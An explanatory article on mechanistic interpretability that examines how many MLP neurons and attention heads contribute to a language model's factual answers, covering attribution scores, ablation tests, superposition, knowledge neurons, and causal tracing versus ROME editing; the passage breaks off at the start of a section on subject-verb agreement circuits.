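# How many neurons and attention heads carry a factual answer, and what the number says about superposition

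## What is being counted, and what superposition claims

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model scores "Austin" highest, although neither Austin nor Texas appears in the prompt. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such outputs by the network's internal parts, and one of its basic questions is how many parts were needed to produce a given output. Published answers range from one neuron to more than a thousand. Researchers also cite these counts in a dispute over the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. Both the counts and the hypothesis assume a particular account of how a model computes its next token.

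### From the prompt to the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that much later work uses. Each token position has one running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, and every part of every layer adds its output to that sum. Because the parts only add to the stream, a later part can cancel what an earlier one put there only by adding the opposite.

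The parts are attention heads and MLP neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out what each adds in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. At the word "is", an attention head computes a weight for every position so far, multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at "is". Only attention heads can carry information computed at "Dallas" to the position where the answer has to appear.

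An MLP neuron works within one position. It has an input vector and an output vector, both fixed in training. The dot product of the input vector with the stream goes through a nonlinear function, and the result is the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. One can think of the input vector as a pattern to match and the output vector as what the network adds when the pattern is present. (In the gated MLPs of newer models the activation is a product of two such readings, but the neuron's contribution keeps the same form.)

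After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "is" with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. These products are the logits, and a further function turns them into probabilities. Write u for the vector that belongs to "Austin". Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

logit(Austin) = u · (starting vector) + Σ over heads of u · (head output) + Σ over neurons of activation × (u · output vector)

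Each term is one component's direct effect on the answer. In an invented case with only four contributors, a head that copies information from "Dallas" adds 2.0 to the logit. One neuron has activation 3.0 and an output vector whose dot product with u is 0.5, so it adds 1.5. A second neuron adds 0.9, and a third, which favours state names over city names, contributes −0.4. The logit is 4.0, and the shares are 50, 37.5, 22.5 and −10 per cent. The negative term makes "explaining 90 per cent of the answer" hard to interpret, because the head and the first neuron reach 87.5 per cent and the second neuron takes the total to 110.

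This arithmetic needs two qualifications. First, transformers rescale the stream before computing the logits, by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the terms are separate only if that factor is held fixed at its value for the given prompt. Second, a single logit has no meaning by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often score a difference, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Dallas", so a neuron that raises both equally is not counted.

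Direct effects also miss everything upstream, which is the larger gap. A neuron that responds to Texas cities at the "Dallas" position adds nothing to the residual stream at "is", so its direct effect on the answer is exactly zero. The answer may still depend on that neuron, because a later attention head carries its output to "is". A count of direct effects therefore covers only the last stage of the computation.

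### Score, rank, cut, test

To include the earlier stages, a researcher needs an attribution score that measures a component's influence through later stages. Researchers usually start with the gradient, which estimates how much the chosen output would change if the component's activation changed slightly. They get the score by multiplying the gradient by the activation, or by the difference between the activations on this prompt and a contrasting one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two versions of this method. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps (ten in their paper) between a baseline activation and the actual one. RelP freezes the nonlinear operations at their values for the prompt, so that attention weights, for example, become constants. This makes the model behave linearly around that prompt,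 and RelP then needs only a single pass.

The researcher ranks the components by score and may keep the top k, or every component whose score is above some fraction of the total. The count is the number of components kept, so it depends on the cutoff. Studies also differ in what they count as one item. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two items, so their totals can exceed the number of distinct neurons involved.

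A score is only an estimate, so the last step is a test on the real network. The researcher ablates components, which means replacing their activations with a neutral value, and observes the output. Ablating the selected set shows whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else shows whether it is sufficient.

Arora and colleagues turn both tests into numbers, following earlier work. Let m be the measured behaviour, such as a logit difference averaged over many prompts. Then:

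faithfulness = [m(selected set only) − m(all ablated)] / [m(whole model) − m(all ablated)]

completeness = [m(all but the selected set) − m(all ablated)] / [m(whole model) − m(all ablated)]

A perfect set has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low score is better. The score measures what remains after the set is removed, which should be nothing if the set contains everything that matters.

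In the invented example, the neutral value is zero, and removing all four contributors leaves nothing. Keeping only the head and the first neuron leaves 3.5 of 4.0, a faithfulness of 0.875. Removing those two instead leaves 0.5, a completeness of 0.125. The two scores always sum to 1 when contributions simply add, so one test would be enough if networks worked that way.

They do not, because later components respond to earlier ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the model GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence, gives the standard example. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running side by side, either of which can produce the answer. If only one is selected, faithfulness is 1 because that circuit can do the job alone, and completeness is also 1 because the other still produces the answer when the first is removed. The selected circuit is sufficient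 but not necessary. The reverse happens when two components must both be active to produce the answer. If only one is selected, faithfulness is 0 because it produces nothing alone, and completeness is 0 because removing it destroys the behaviour. When a count is reported with only one of these figures, the counted components may be one of two duplicates, or a bottleneck that cannot produce the answer by itself.

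The original criterion was stricter than the single completeness score. It requires that removing any subset of the selected components have the same effect on the selected set as on the whole model. The formula above tests only one subset, the entire set, so a set can pass it even when there is a backup that only a partial removal would expose. A set of 20 components has over a million subsets, so *Interpretability in the Wild* samples them.

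The neutral value is also a choice. Zero is simple, but setting a neuron to zero when it rarely takes that value may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Using the neuron's average over many prompts reduces this problem. A third option, activation patching, takes the value from a contrasting prompt, such as one about Oakland, whose answer would be Sacramento. The choice affects which components appear important. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports notable differences between the components found with zeros and with averages, even where the zero-ablated set is highly faithful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with averages, but the resulting circuits were less complete and looked unsatisfying on inspection. A likely reason is that the contrasting prompt shares part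 of the task. The Oakland prompt, for example, also asks for a capital, so patching preserves whatever in the model carries "name a capital city", and the selected set can rely on it without including it.

These differences make it risky to compare faithfulness scores across papers. Arora and colleagues mainly use logit differences and averages. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a model built to have sparse, readable neurons, measures the probability of the answer token and sets ablated neurons to zero. One set selected in that paper has 11 neurons, with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. These neurons are nearly sufficient for the answer, but some of its probability remains without them.

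The set must also be small, because otherwise the whole model would pass every test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) lists small size alongside faithfulness and completeness, and notes that these requirements conflict, since smaller sets tend to be less faithful. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a related check, minimality, which tests whether ablating random members of the set changes the behaviour. If it does not, the set contains members that the behaviour doesn't need.

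### Why neurons, and what else there might be to count

Counting neurons makes sense only if a neuron is a natural unit. The residual stream has no such unit, because one could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model with different coordinates but identical outputs. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The literature therefore calls the layer's axes a privileged basis. Having a privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

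In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known account of why it might not. They assume that a network represents features, meaning properties of the input such as "plays baseball", as directions in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room to represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions, along nearly orthogonal directions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it.

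Sparsity makes the interference between features tolerable. Most features are absent from most text, so two that overlap seldom appear together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. The first feature adds 1 to the value and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first and a negative value indicates the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. Above p = 0.5, sharing gives the larger error.

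With three features in two dimensions the interference becomes easier to see. Space three unit vectors evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2), c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −1/2. If only feature a is active, at strength 1, the network's vector is (1, 0), and the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes them and makes the reading exact. If a and b are both active at strength 1, the vector is (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. After the ReLU, the right two features remain, but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their vectors sum to zero, and the input looks the same as one with no features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy,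 Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for red, green and blue, and shows that a dark red and a pale salmon land on the same point. If at most two of the three primary colours can be present, each point represents only one colour.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with errors weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition did not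 occur without the ReLU, because in a purely linear network the harm from interference always outweighs the gain from an extra feature.

So superposition can happen in trained networks, at least very small ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their case for superposition in real language models is based partly on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and which superposition would explain. It is also based partly on a counting argument. A language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Large models can supply facts about little-known people, including several of the paper's own authors, whose names must occur much less than once in a million tokens. There are presumably more such people than neurons in the model, so if each person has a feature, features must share neurons.

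Neither step of this argument is secure. Elhage and colleagues give no count of the people, hence the "presumably". The argument also assumes that each person needs their own feature, but a model might represent a person by a combination of features it also uses for others. Polysemantic neurons aren't conclusive evidence of superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can lie at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other or outnumber the neurons. They therefore define superposition by the features' directions rather than by how neurons respond. The directions must overlap, and some single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

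If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to find and list directions instead of neurons. They most often try to do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million entries on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 entries were active at any token. The researchers chose the dictionary's size, and roughly 65 per cent of the entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the 34 million does not measure how many features the model has.

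### Three ideas under one name

People often describe a model's knowledge as "distributed", which can mean at least two very different arrangements. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates them with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off must represent sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours.

The simplest scheme gives each object its own neuron, one for red triangles, one for red squares, and so on up to sixteen. Neuroscientists call this a local code, and its extreme form is the "grandmother cell", which responds only to one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the idea began as a joke. The neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston is not a true example, because it also responded to Lisa Kudrow. The equivalent for facts is a neuron that is active only for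 the capital of Texas. A local code needs many neurons, but it is flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion, and a later neuron can pick out any set of objects.

Composition needs eight neurons, four for shapes and four for colours. The "red" and "triangle" neurons together represent a red triangle. This representation is distributed, since no single neuron stands for the object, but each neuron has one clear meaning and is used for many objects. In a language model, a "country" neuron that contributes to answers about capitals, currencies and languages would be of this kind, as would a "Texas" neuron that helps with both Austin and Houston. Several such neurons might contribute to one answer without any of them being polysemantic.

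Four neurons are enough if one numbers the objects from 0 to 15 and writes the number in binary. This is the most extreme form of superposition. Each neuron is on for half of the objects, which may have nothing in common, and one can learn almost nothing from its state without knowing the states of the other three. But the network can represent only one object at a time, and a later neuron can no longer pick out most colours or shapes with a simple weighted sum.

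In Olah's analysis, composition and superposition trade off because both use the same set of possible patterns. With m on-off neurons, a network can store either m features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never combine, but not both. In intermediate arrangements, combinations are possible but rare. In Thorpe's example, colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes, so "green" is one pair of neurons and "square" is another. Olah's note is informal and assumes on-off neurons, whereas real activations are graded, but the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show a similar mixture. At intermediate sparsity, the same trained network had some neurons devoted to a single important feature and others shared by several minor features.

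## The case for a few hundred neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) coined the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, and much of the later argument about how many neurons carry a fact starts from their results. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing the text. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They wanted to know which of these neurons the model uses to complete a typical prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin".

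### Four neurons per fact

Dai and colleagues scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank with integrated gradients. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt, and let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when that activation is x and no other neuron in the formula changes. Then:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral equals P(a) − P(0). The score is therefore how much the answer's probability drops when that neuron is set to zero. If two neurons can each supply "Dublin", both score near zero, because removing only one of them barely changes the probability.

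Dai and colleagues used two cut-offs to turn the scores into a count. On each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20 per cent of the highest score. Some of these might have more to do with the sentence's grammar or vocabulary than with the fact, so the researchers compared several phrasings of the same fact and kept only the neurons shared by a set percentage of them. This percentage started at 70, and they moved it up or down in steps of five points, separately for each relation (such as "capital of"), until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

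Dai and colleagues selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. Their procedure aimed for between two and five, so the average is almost no evidence of how many neurons BERT needs. The experiments did show that such a small set can affect the answer. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent.

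The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. The method selected two neurons for the fact linking Ireland and Dublin, and Dai and colleagues checked them on sentences from the web. Their average activation was 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but 1.27 on one praising it as a destination. This is better evidence than the zeroing experiment because the web sentences played no part in selecting the neurons. The method selected neurons because zeroing them does damage, so that experiment was bound to find some damage.

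After the 29 per cent drop, the answer still had 71 per cent of its original probability. The four neurons influence the answer, but most of BERT's ability to give it depends on other parts of the model.

### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for larger sets and included attention. They gave two models that predict the next token, GPT-2-large and Llama-7B, trivia questions whose answer is a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. They kept only the sentences where the correct token ranked in the model's top ten and above every other word of its type, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. Even in these sentences, the correct token's probability averaged only 21.5 per cent in Llama-7B and 7.1 per cent in GPT-2-large.

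To compare attention with MLP layers, Yu and Ananiadou divide each attention head into smaller units. A head first multiplies the vector at each position by a value matrix, which gives a short list of numbers (128 of them in Llama-7B). An output matrix then turns this list back into a full-length vector. Each entry in the short list is an "attention neuron". Its input vector is a row of the value matrix, its output vector is a column of the output matrix, and the head's attention weight scales what it adds to the stream. Llama-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 MLP neurons, so the total of both kinds is:

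32 × (32 × 128 + 11,008) = 483,328

Attention neurons are less natural units than MLP neurons because no nonlinear function acts on the short list. As with the residual stream, one could rotate the list's coordinates and have exactly the same head with different attention neurons.

The score for either kind of neuron is the increase in the log probability of the correct token w when the neuron adds its vector v to the stream h:

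importance(v) = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

Here p(w | x) is the probability the model would give to w if x were its final vector. Yu and Ananiadou use a vocabulary of four tokens, with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, to illustrate how a neuron changes that probability. The first token starts with a probability of 3 per cent. A neuron that adds 3 to its logit and 1 to each of the others raises this to 20 per cent, which gives a score of about 1.8 with natural logarithms. If the neuron's activation doubles, it adds 6 and 2 instead, and the probability rises to 64 per cent and the score to 3.0.

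The logarithm matters because plain probability rises late. Yu and Ananiadou moved the stream in 60 equal steps from its starting vector to its final one. In Llama-7B, the log probability climbed almost steadily over the first 40 steps, while most of the rise in plain probability came in the last 20. They therefore found neurons only in layers 23 to 31 when they scored by plain probability, but from layer 17 onwards when they scored by log probability.

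The score takes only one pass through the model to compute, but it is based on the residual stream partway through the model, and later layers may strengthen or cancel what a neuron has added. Yu and Ananiadou therefore tested the score by ablation. For each sentence, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero and ran the model again. They repeated this with ten neurons chosen by each of seven other methods.

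| How the ten MLP neurons were chosen | Probability of the correct token, Llama-7B (%) | GPT-2-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Increase in log probability | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Increase in probability | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Activation × closeness of the answer to the top of the neuron's token ranking | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| The same closeness, without the activation | 18.1 | 5.8 |
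| Length of the output vector | 21.3 | 7.1 |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Activation | 22.9 | 8.6 |

Removing ten of the 352,256 neurons in Llama-7B's MLP layers thus eliminates more than half of the answer's probability. The bottom rows show that the size of a neuron's contribution doesn't explain this. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the ten neurons that added the longest vectors to the residual stream, the correct token became slightly more likely.

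They then extended the ablation to the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons and the 100 highest-scoring MLP neurons for each sentence. The scores of these 300 neurons add up to roughly the net total for all neurons. Zeroing them cut the correct token's probability by 99.2 per cent in GPT-2-large and 99.6 per cent in Llama-7B, while zeroing 300 random neurons cut it by 0.14 per cent. (One passage in the appendix gives lower figures, 98.7 and 97.1 per cent, but the appendix's table agrees with the main text.) The 300 neurons are 0.13 per cent of the 230,400 in GPT-2-large and about 0.06 per cent of those in Llama-7B.

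Yu and Ananiadou call these "value neurons" because their output vectors promote the answer directly. One value neuron in GPT-2-large promotes the names of countries, including Chile, Finland and Ireland. But a value neuron needs an input that activates it, and a count of value neurons leaves out whatever supplies that input.

To find those earlier neurons, Yu and Ananiadou use the fact that the stream is a sum. A value neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its input vector with the stream, and this splits into one term for each earlier component:

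input vector · stream = Σ over earlier components of (input vector · component's output)

A neuron with a large term, which they call a "query neuron", helps activate the value neuron but doesn't have to promote the answer itself. For attention neurons, they compute these terms at every position in the prompt, so the method can find an early MLP neuron at "Dallas" that has no direct effect on "Austin".

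Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for each sentence, taken from the shallower MLP layers, lowered the answer's probability by about 95 per cent in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1 per cent. The results suggest that MLP neurons in early and middle layers activate attention neurons in higher layers, which promote the answer and also activate MLP neurons in the last layers. Most of the value neurons had output vectors that made sense as lists of related words, but most of the query neurons didn't, so it remains unclear what they respond to.

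The figure of a few hundred therefore covers only the last stage of the computation. Including the query neurons brings the total to up to 1,300, or 0.27 per cent of Llama-7B's neurons.

Both models are old, with GPT-2 dating from 2019 and the first Llama models from 2023. Newer studies cover more recent and larger models but don't always count the same thing. For instance, the dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contains directions rather than neurons.

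### What the ablations establish

The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it seems, because Yu and Ananiadou chose the 300 neurons separately for each sentence and for promoting the correct token. Removing neurons chosen this way would hurt the answer in almost any network.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model has 480,000 neurons, none of which has any special connection to the fact. On a given sentence, each adds a random amount to the answer's logit, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.005. The largest 300 contributions will be around 0.0175 each and add up to about 5.2. If the other logits stay the same, removing these neurons lowers the answer's probability from 21.5 per cent to below 0.2 per cent, a drop of more than 99 per cent. Removing 300 random neurons changes the logit by about 0.09, up on some sentences and down on others,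 so the average effect is close to zero. The contrast between 99.6 and 0.14 per cent could therefore appear in a model where no neuron specialises in anything.

The ablations also show only that the answer depends on the 300 neurons. Yu and Ananiadou did not keep those 300 and ablate everything else, so there is no faithfulness score, and the 300 could be a bottleneck that depends on the work of many thousands of other neurons. The query neurons are direct evidence of this dependence, since removing them is nearly as damaging as removing the value neurons.

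Using zero as the neutral value is also riskier with 300 or 1,000 neurons at once than with one. The answer might disappear because the model has stopped working properly. One way to check this is to test whether unrelated answers survive the same ablation. Yu and Ananiadou did so when they ablated whole attention heads, which affected unrelated answers much less, but the experiments with 300 and 1,000 neurons lack this comparison.

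Erasing knowledge neurons can damage a model's general ability to predict text. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) erased these neurons by setting the corresponding MLP weights to zero, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons for one phrasing of a fact raised perplexity by about 5 per cent. For the facts whose neurons varied most between phrasings, erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised it by 105 per cent. Damage on that scale would make many answers less likely, even those unrelated to the erased neurons.

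### Facts or word patterns

Even a neuron with a large and specific effect may not hold a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences with a blank before a noun, to be filled with "this" or "that" if the noun was singular and "these" or "those" if it was plural. If the method finds stored facts, there is no obvious reason for it to find neurons for this task.

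The search found two neurons. The singular neuron appeared in 93 per cent of the cases with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". The plural neuron appeared in every case with "these" or "those", and neither neuron appeared in cases of the opposite number. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely before plural nouns, although the search had not used these words. "Scattered" became less likely too, though it is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and only more common before a plural one. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together more closely than the rule of grammar.

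The grammar neurons were as concentrated as the fact neurons and sat in the same upper layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and that calling these patterns knowledge is a mistake. They add that the neurons rarely determine the model's output. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, they cite other researchers' tests, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

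This is a problem for the claim that BERT stores "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" in two neurons, because the same method would show that it stores plurality in one. It is less of a problem for a count of carriers, which requires only that the neurons contribute to the answer, not that they contain the fact. A neuron that promotes plural words wherever they fit contributes to the answer in many sentences. This resembles the composition scheme in Olah's account of distributed representations, where a neuron with one meaning is used in many ways.

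### Different wordings, different neurons

If a fact has its own neurons, they should be the same however one asks for it. Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact they found the knowledge neurons for several phrasings and computed a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons selected for more than one phrasing) / (neurons selected for any phrasing)

Suppose three phrasings select the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D, E}. Only one of the five neurons, B, appears more than once, so the consistency is 0.2. This measure is lenient, since B counts even though the third phrasing doesn't select it.

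Chen and colleagues set a threshold for each model and called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below that threshold. In Llama 3 8B, 77 per cent of the facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods. The figure was 55 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 42 per cent for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores are low everywhere. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 8B had an average score between 0.16 and 0.19, so more than four-fifths of their neurons appeared for only one phrasing.

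Chen and colleagues erased the neurons identified for one phrasing of a fact in Llama 3 8B and scored the effect on the fact's other phrasings, where 1 would be complete success. Consistent facts scored 0.30 and inconsistent ones 0.04. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity. They propose that knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them a given wording activates.

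Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, found the same variation in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They took 1,000 facts, had another model rewrite each one four times, and compared the neurons that Dai and colleagues' attribution method selected for the five versions. Each version had 15.3 neurons on average, and two versions of a fact shared about a third of them. (The paper gives the overlap as 27.5 per cent in one place and 37.3 in another.)

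These results change the meaning of the original figure of 4.13 neurons. Dai and colleagues counted only neurons that most phrasings shared, which leaves out neurons involved only in particular wordings. Those may be most of the neurons involved in any one prompt.

Still, low overlap exaggerates the difference between phrasings. A neuron that scores 21 per cent of the maximum on one prompt and 19 per cent on the next is in one set but not the other, although its contribution has barely changed. Some differences are also expected, because the model has just processed different words at the end of "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" than at the end of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Neither point explains the erasure results, in which removing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings.

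Huang and colleagues also questioned whether the selected neurons matter more than others. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct answer in 72.4 per cent of samples, but zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it in 82.6 per cent. The experiment counted only whether the probability rose or fell, so a fall from 20 per cent to 19.99 counted as much as a fall from 20 to 5. It therefore can't show that selected and random neurons are equivalent. Dai and colleagues measured the size of the change, and in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment random neurons had almost no effect on average.

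Huang and colleagues argue that models localise capabilities instead of individual facts. When they averaged the attribution scores over a dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages, the selection became very stable, with an overlap of 96 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Part of this stability comes from the averaging, which removes whatever is particular to one example. But the result, like the grammar neurons of Niu and colleagues, suggests that the most reliable neurons have general functions.

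### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a fact is located in a model by changing the model there. In BERT, Dai and colleagues altered the output vectors of about four knowledge neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34 per cent of cases. The same change to random neurons never succeeded, but this comparison is weak because a random neuron that is inactive on the prompt adds nothing, whatever its output vector.

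The best-known work of this kind is by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, a method for finding facts, and ROME, a method for changing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) test whether causal tracing helps with editing facts.

Causal tracing begins with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which GPT-J completes with "Seattle" with 92 per cent probability. Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1 per cent. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but restores the values from the clean run at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers must have carried information about it. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits a single MLP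 layer in that region, by default layer 6 in GPT-J, to make the model give a new answer.

ROME's success at editing facts seemed to confirm the tracing. Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

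The reason is that ROME succeeds at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues found that its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. They also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results matched edit success most closely when the edit forced the correct answer on a noisy prompt, which is nearly what tracing itself does, but even then they explained only an extra 3 per cent of the variation.

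Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. A successful edit shows that a change at some point in the model can control the answer, but not that the original answer came from there. This removes some of the support for knowledge neurons. It also weakens an objection to them, because by the same reasoning a failed edit doesn't prove that the fact is somewhere else.

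Niu and colleagues found that a successful ROME edit can change how a model completes certain sentences without changing the rest of what it can output about the subject. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

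### Three meanings of "localised"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "localised", which can refer to three separate properties:

- **Representational localisation** means that one can read the information from a few units. The Dublin neurons have this property to some degree, since their activations distinguish sentences about the capital from other sentences about the city. The model might contain the same information elsewhere, and it need not use the units from which a researcher can read it.
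- **Causal localisation** means that intervening on a few units changes the behaviour. The ablations of Dai and colleagues and of Yu and Ananiadou belong here, and so does causal tracing. A claim of this kind should state whether the units are necessary, sufficient or both.
- **Editable localisation** means that changing a small part of the model's weights changes the fact and leaves unrelated facts alone. ROME is evidence of this, but to show that one region is special a researcher would have to compare it with others, and Hase and colleagues found that many regions work about equally well.

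None of these three implies another. A fact could be easy to read from ten neurons that the model doesn't use, or easy to change by editing a layer that normally contributes nothing to it. All three also depend on whether "the fact" means one sentence or every way of asking the question.

Defenders of a small count can argue only that, on a given prompt, neurons contribute very unequally to the answer, so a tiny share of them makes a large difference. This causal claim is narrower than the disputed claims that these neurons store the fact, would be the same for another wording, or could produce the answer alone, and it doesn't depend on them.

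The best evidence for this is the experiment with ten neurons, not the more dramatic one with 300. In the invented model where every contribution is random, zeroing the ten MLP neurons that contribute most would lower the answer from 21.5 per cent only to about 18. In Llama-7B it fell to 9.2 per cent. Giving all the invented model's neurons larger random contributions could match that fall, but removing the top 300 would then lower the answer far more than it did in Llama-7B. The real contributions must therefore include a few much larger than a normal distribution would produce. Those few are not simply the most active neurons or the ones that add the longest vectors, since removing those did not lower the answer.

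## Small neuron circuits and the choice of unit

The counts for BERT and Llama-7B came without a faithfulness score, and Yu and Ananiadou tested their 300 neurons on the same sentences they had used to choose them. Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring faithfulness and completeness on sentences they had not used for the selection. They found that about 200 MLP neurons come close to a perfect score on both measures. However, they tested a grammar task, and their evidence about facts is weaker.

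### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

The task is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". Arora and colleagues used a standard benchmark with four sentence patterns, some of which put other words between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other verb form, so "The parents" is paired with "The parent". They measured behaviour as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other.

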